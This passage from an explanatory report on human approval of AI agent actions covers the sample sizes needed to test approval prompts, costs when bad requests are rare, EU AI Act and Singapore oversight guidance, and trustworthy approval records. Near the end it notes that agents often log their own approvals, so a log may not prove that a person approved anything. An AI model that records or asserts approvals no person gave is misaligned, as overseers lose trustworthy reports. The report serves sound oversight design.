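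Feedback might help people improve. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and their success with silent defects then rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35, though their confidence hardly changed. Practice could also explain the improvement.

### How many bad requests a test needs

Small improvements are very hard to detect. Take the difference between the log and the ledger in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where the unsafe approval rate was 32.5% with one and 24.2% with the other. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, using the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of bad requests it needs for each version is about

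n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from the 5% standard and the 80% chance. The bracketed term is 0.219 + 0.183 = 0.403, and the squared difference is 0.00694, so n is about 455. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per interface. An experiment of that size would detect such a difference only about 30% of the time, so it is not surprising that theirs was inconclusive.

The formula treats every answer as independent, but one person's answers tend to be similar. For example, a careless approver may approve all six bad requests they see. The company can allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of bad requests each person answers and r is the correlation between one person's answers. With six bad requests per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so the company needs about 683 bad requests, or 114 people, per version.

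Few companies have that many approvers, but a large improvement can be detected with far fewer. Detecting the difference between the conventional prompt (55.0%) and the ledger (24.2%) takes about 36 bad requests per version, or 54 with the same multiplier. Nine people answering six each would be enough. A company should start by comparing its current prompt with a full request, and test finer points of layout when it has more data.

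A drop in legitimate approvals is harder to measure than the full request's benefit. The legitimate approval rate fell from 91.7% with the prompt to 85.8% with the ledger. Detecting a drop of that size takes about 457 good requests per version, before allowing for repeated answers. A test with 54 good requests could easily miss it.

### When bad requests are rare

The first comparison of these two designs assumed one bad request in a hundred. In real work, the share may be closer to one in 200. Over 10,000 requests, that means 50 bad ones and 9,950 good ones. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger would have these effects:

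- Bad actions stopped: 50 × 30.8% ≈ 15
- Extra good actions refused: 9,950 × 5.8% ≈ 580

The ledger would therefore stop one bad action for about every 38 good ones it caused people to refuse. It pays only if a bad approval costs at least 38 times as much as a wrong refusal. This break-even point depends heavily on how common bad requests are:

| Share of requests that are bad | How many times costlier a bad approval must be |
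|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 20 | 3.6 |
| 1 in 200 | 38 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 378 |

In the running case, a wrongly approved deletion costs 19 times as much as a wrongly refused one if waiting is the only alternative. If one request in 200 is bad, the fuller request would not be worthwhile at that ratio. When archiving is also possible, the ratio is more than 4,000, and the fuller request is clearly worthwhile. A company can use the fuller request for actions with a high ratio and keep the short prompt for the rest.

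The ledger also adds reading time. The median decision took 16.9 seconds longer with the ledger than with the prompt, or about 47 hours over 10,000 requests and three hours for each bad action stopped.

These results are rough. With 120 good requests per interface, the data are compatible with anything from about 200 fewer refusals to nearly 1,400 more, even before allowing for repeated answers. The number of bad actions stopped could be from about 10 to 21.

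People may also behave differently when bad requests are rare. In a 2005 visual search study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments by Wolfe's group, people looking for rare targets also raised fewer false alarms, because they became more willing to answer "nothing there". If approvers react the same way, they will approve more of the bad requests and refuse fewer of the good ones, so the calculation could shift in either direction. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how common violations are.

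Two follow-ups to the visual search experiment suggest remedies. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty key presses. Others have since found that the effect can persist with harder images, such as baggage X-rays. Still, waiting ten seconds before carrying out an approved deletion would cause little delay and would let the approver take back a hasty click. Wolfe's group also found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced later misses. Seeded requests could provide such practice, although reading a request is different from searching an image.

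At the real rate of one bad request in 200, collecting 455 bad requests would take 91,000 requests per version. Even the 36 needed to compare the prompt with the full request would take 7,200. A company can instead compare designs in a short test where half the requests are bad, then estimate the unsafe approval rate in normal work by planting rare bad requests over several months. That rate can be high. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

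### What the law and official guidance ask for

Test results may eventually matter to regulators as well. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text, published online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 14 sets no pass mark and doesn't mention approval requests, but a seeded test could provide evidence on each point:

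| What overseers must be able to do | Test result that would be evidence |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | They refuse requests with an unexpected item, such as a thirteenth snapshot |
| Stay aware of automation bias | They refuse bad requests about as often when the agent recommends approval as when it recommends nothing |
| Interpret the output correctly | They can explain what the action would do and what the 2% refers to |
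| Disregard, override or reverse the output | They choose another option, and the agent carries out that one |
| Stop the system safely | In a drill, they halt the archiving job midway and every original survives |

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The law that postponed them, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until someone changes their design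 significantly. An agent that manages an ordinary company's database would probably not count as high-risk.

The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to enforce because awareness of a bias is difficult to observe and may not prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A seeded test measures what people do, so it can show whether a particular screen in a particular workplace makes them accept bad advice.

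Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Version 1.5 followed in May, with an update in June. The framework is not law, so it has no date of application. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions. Requests should be short and clear, without long logs, but should include useful details such as the risk or a confidence score. For high-risk actions, a company can require people to give written reasons before they approve or reject.

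Asking for reasons for and against the action avoids favouring approval. A request can replace a confidence score with the estimated risk of a specific event and the basis for that estimate, such as the 3 holds in 150 data sets.

IMDA also recommends training approvers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. The May version adds that companies should monitor how often people override agents and how fast they respond. These numbers are easy to collect but can be misleading. If one request in 200 is bad, a perfect approver would override only one more request in every 200 than someone who approves everything. At the rates in the ledger experiment, people using the conventional prompt would override about 8.5% of requests, and nearly all of them by mistake. Auditors can tell these three approvers apart by including seeded requests.

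The records also have to be trustworthy. AWS recommends logging who made each decision, why and when. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) says that agents often record their own approvals, so a log of confirmations may not prove that a person approved anything. It suggests imagining that nobody gave the approval but everything else was the same. If the independent records would look no different, they don't support the claim that someone approved. Companies often handle payments in a similar way, with one person approving a payment, another making it, and a separate record of the approval. For a seeded test, the approval software should store the approvers' answers where the agent can't write, along with the exact version of the request each approver saw.
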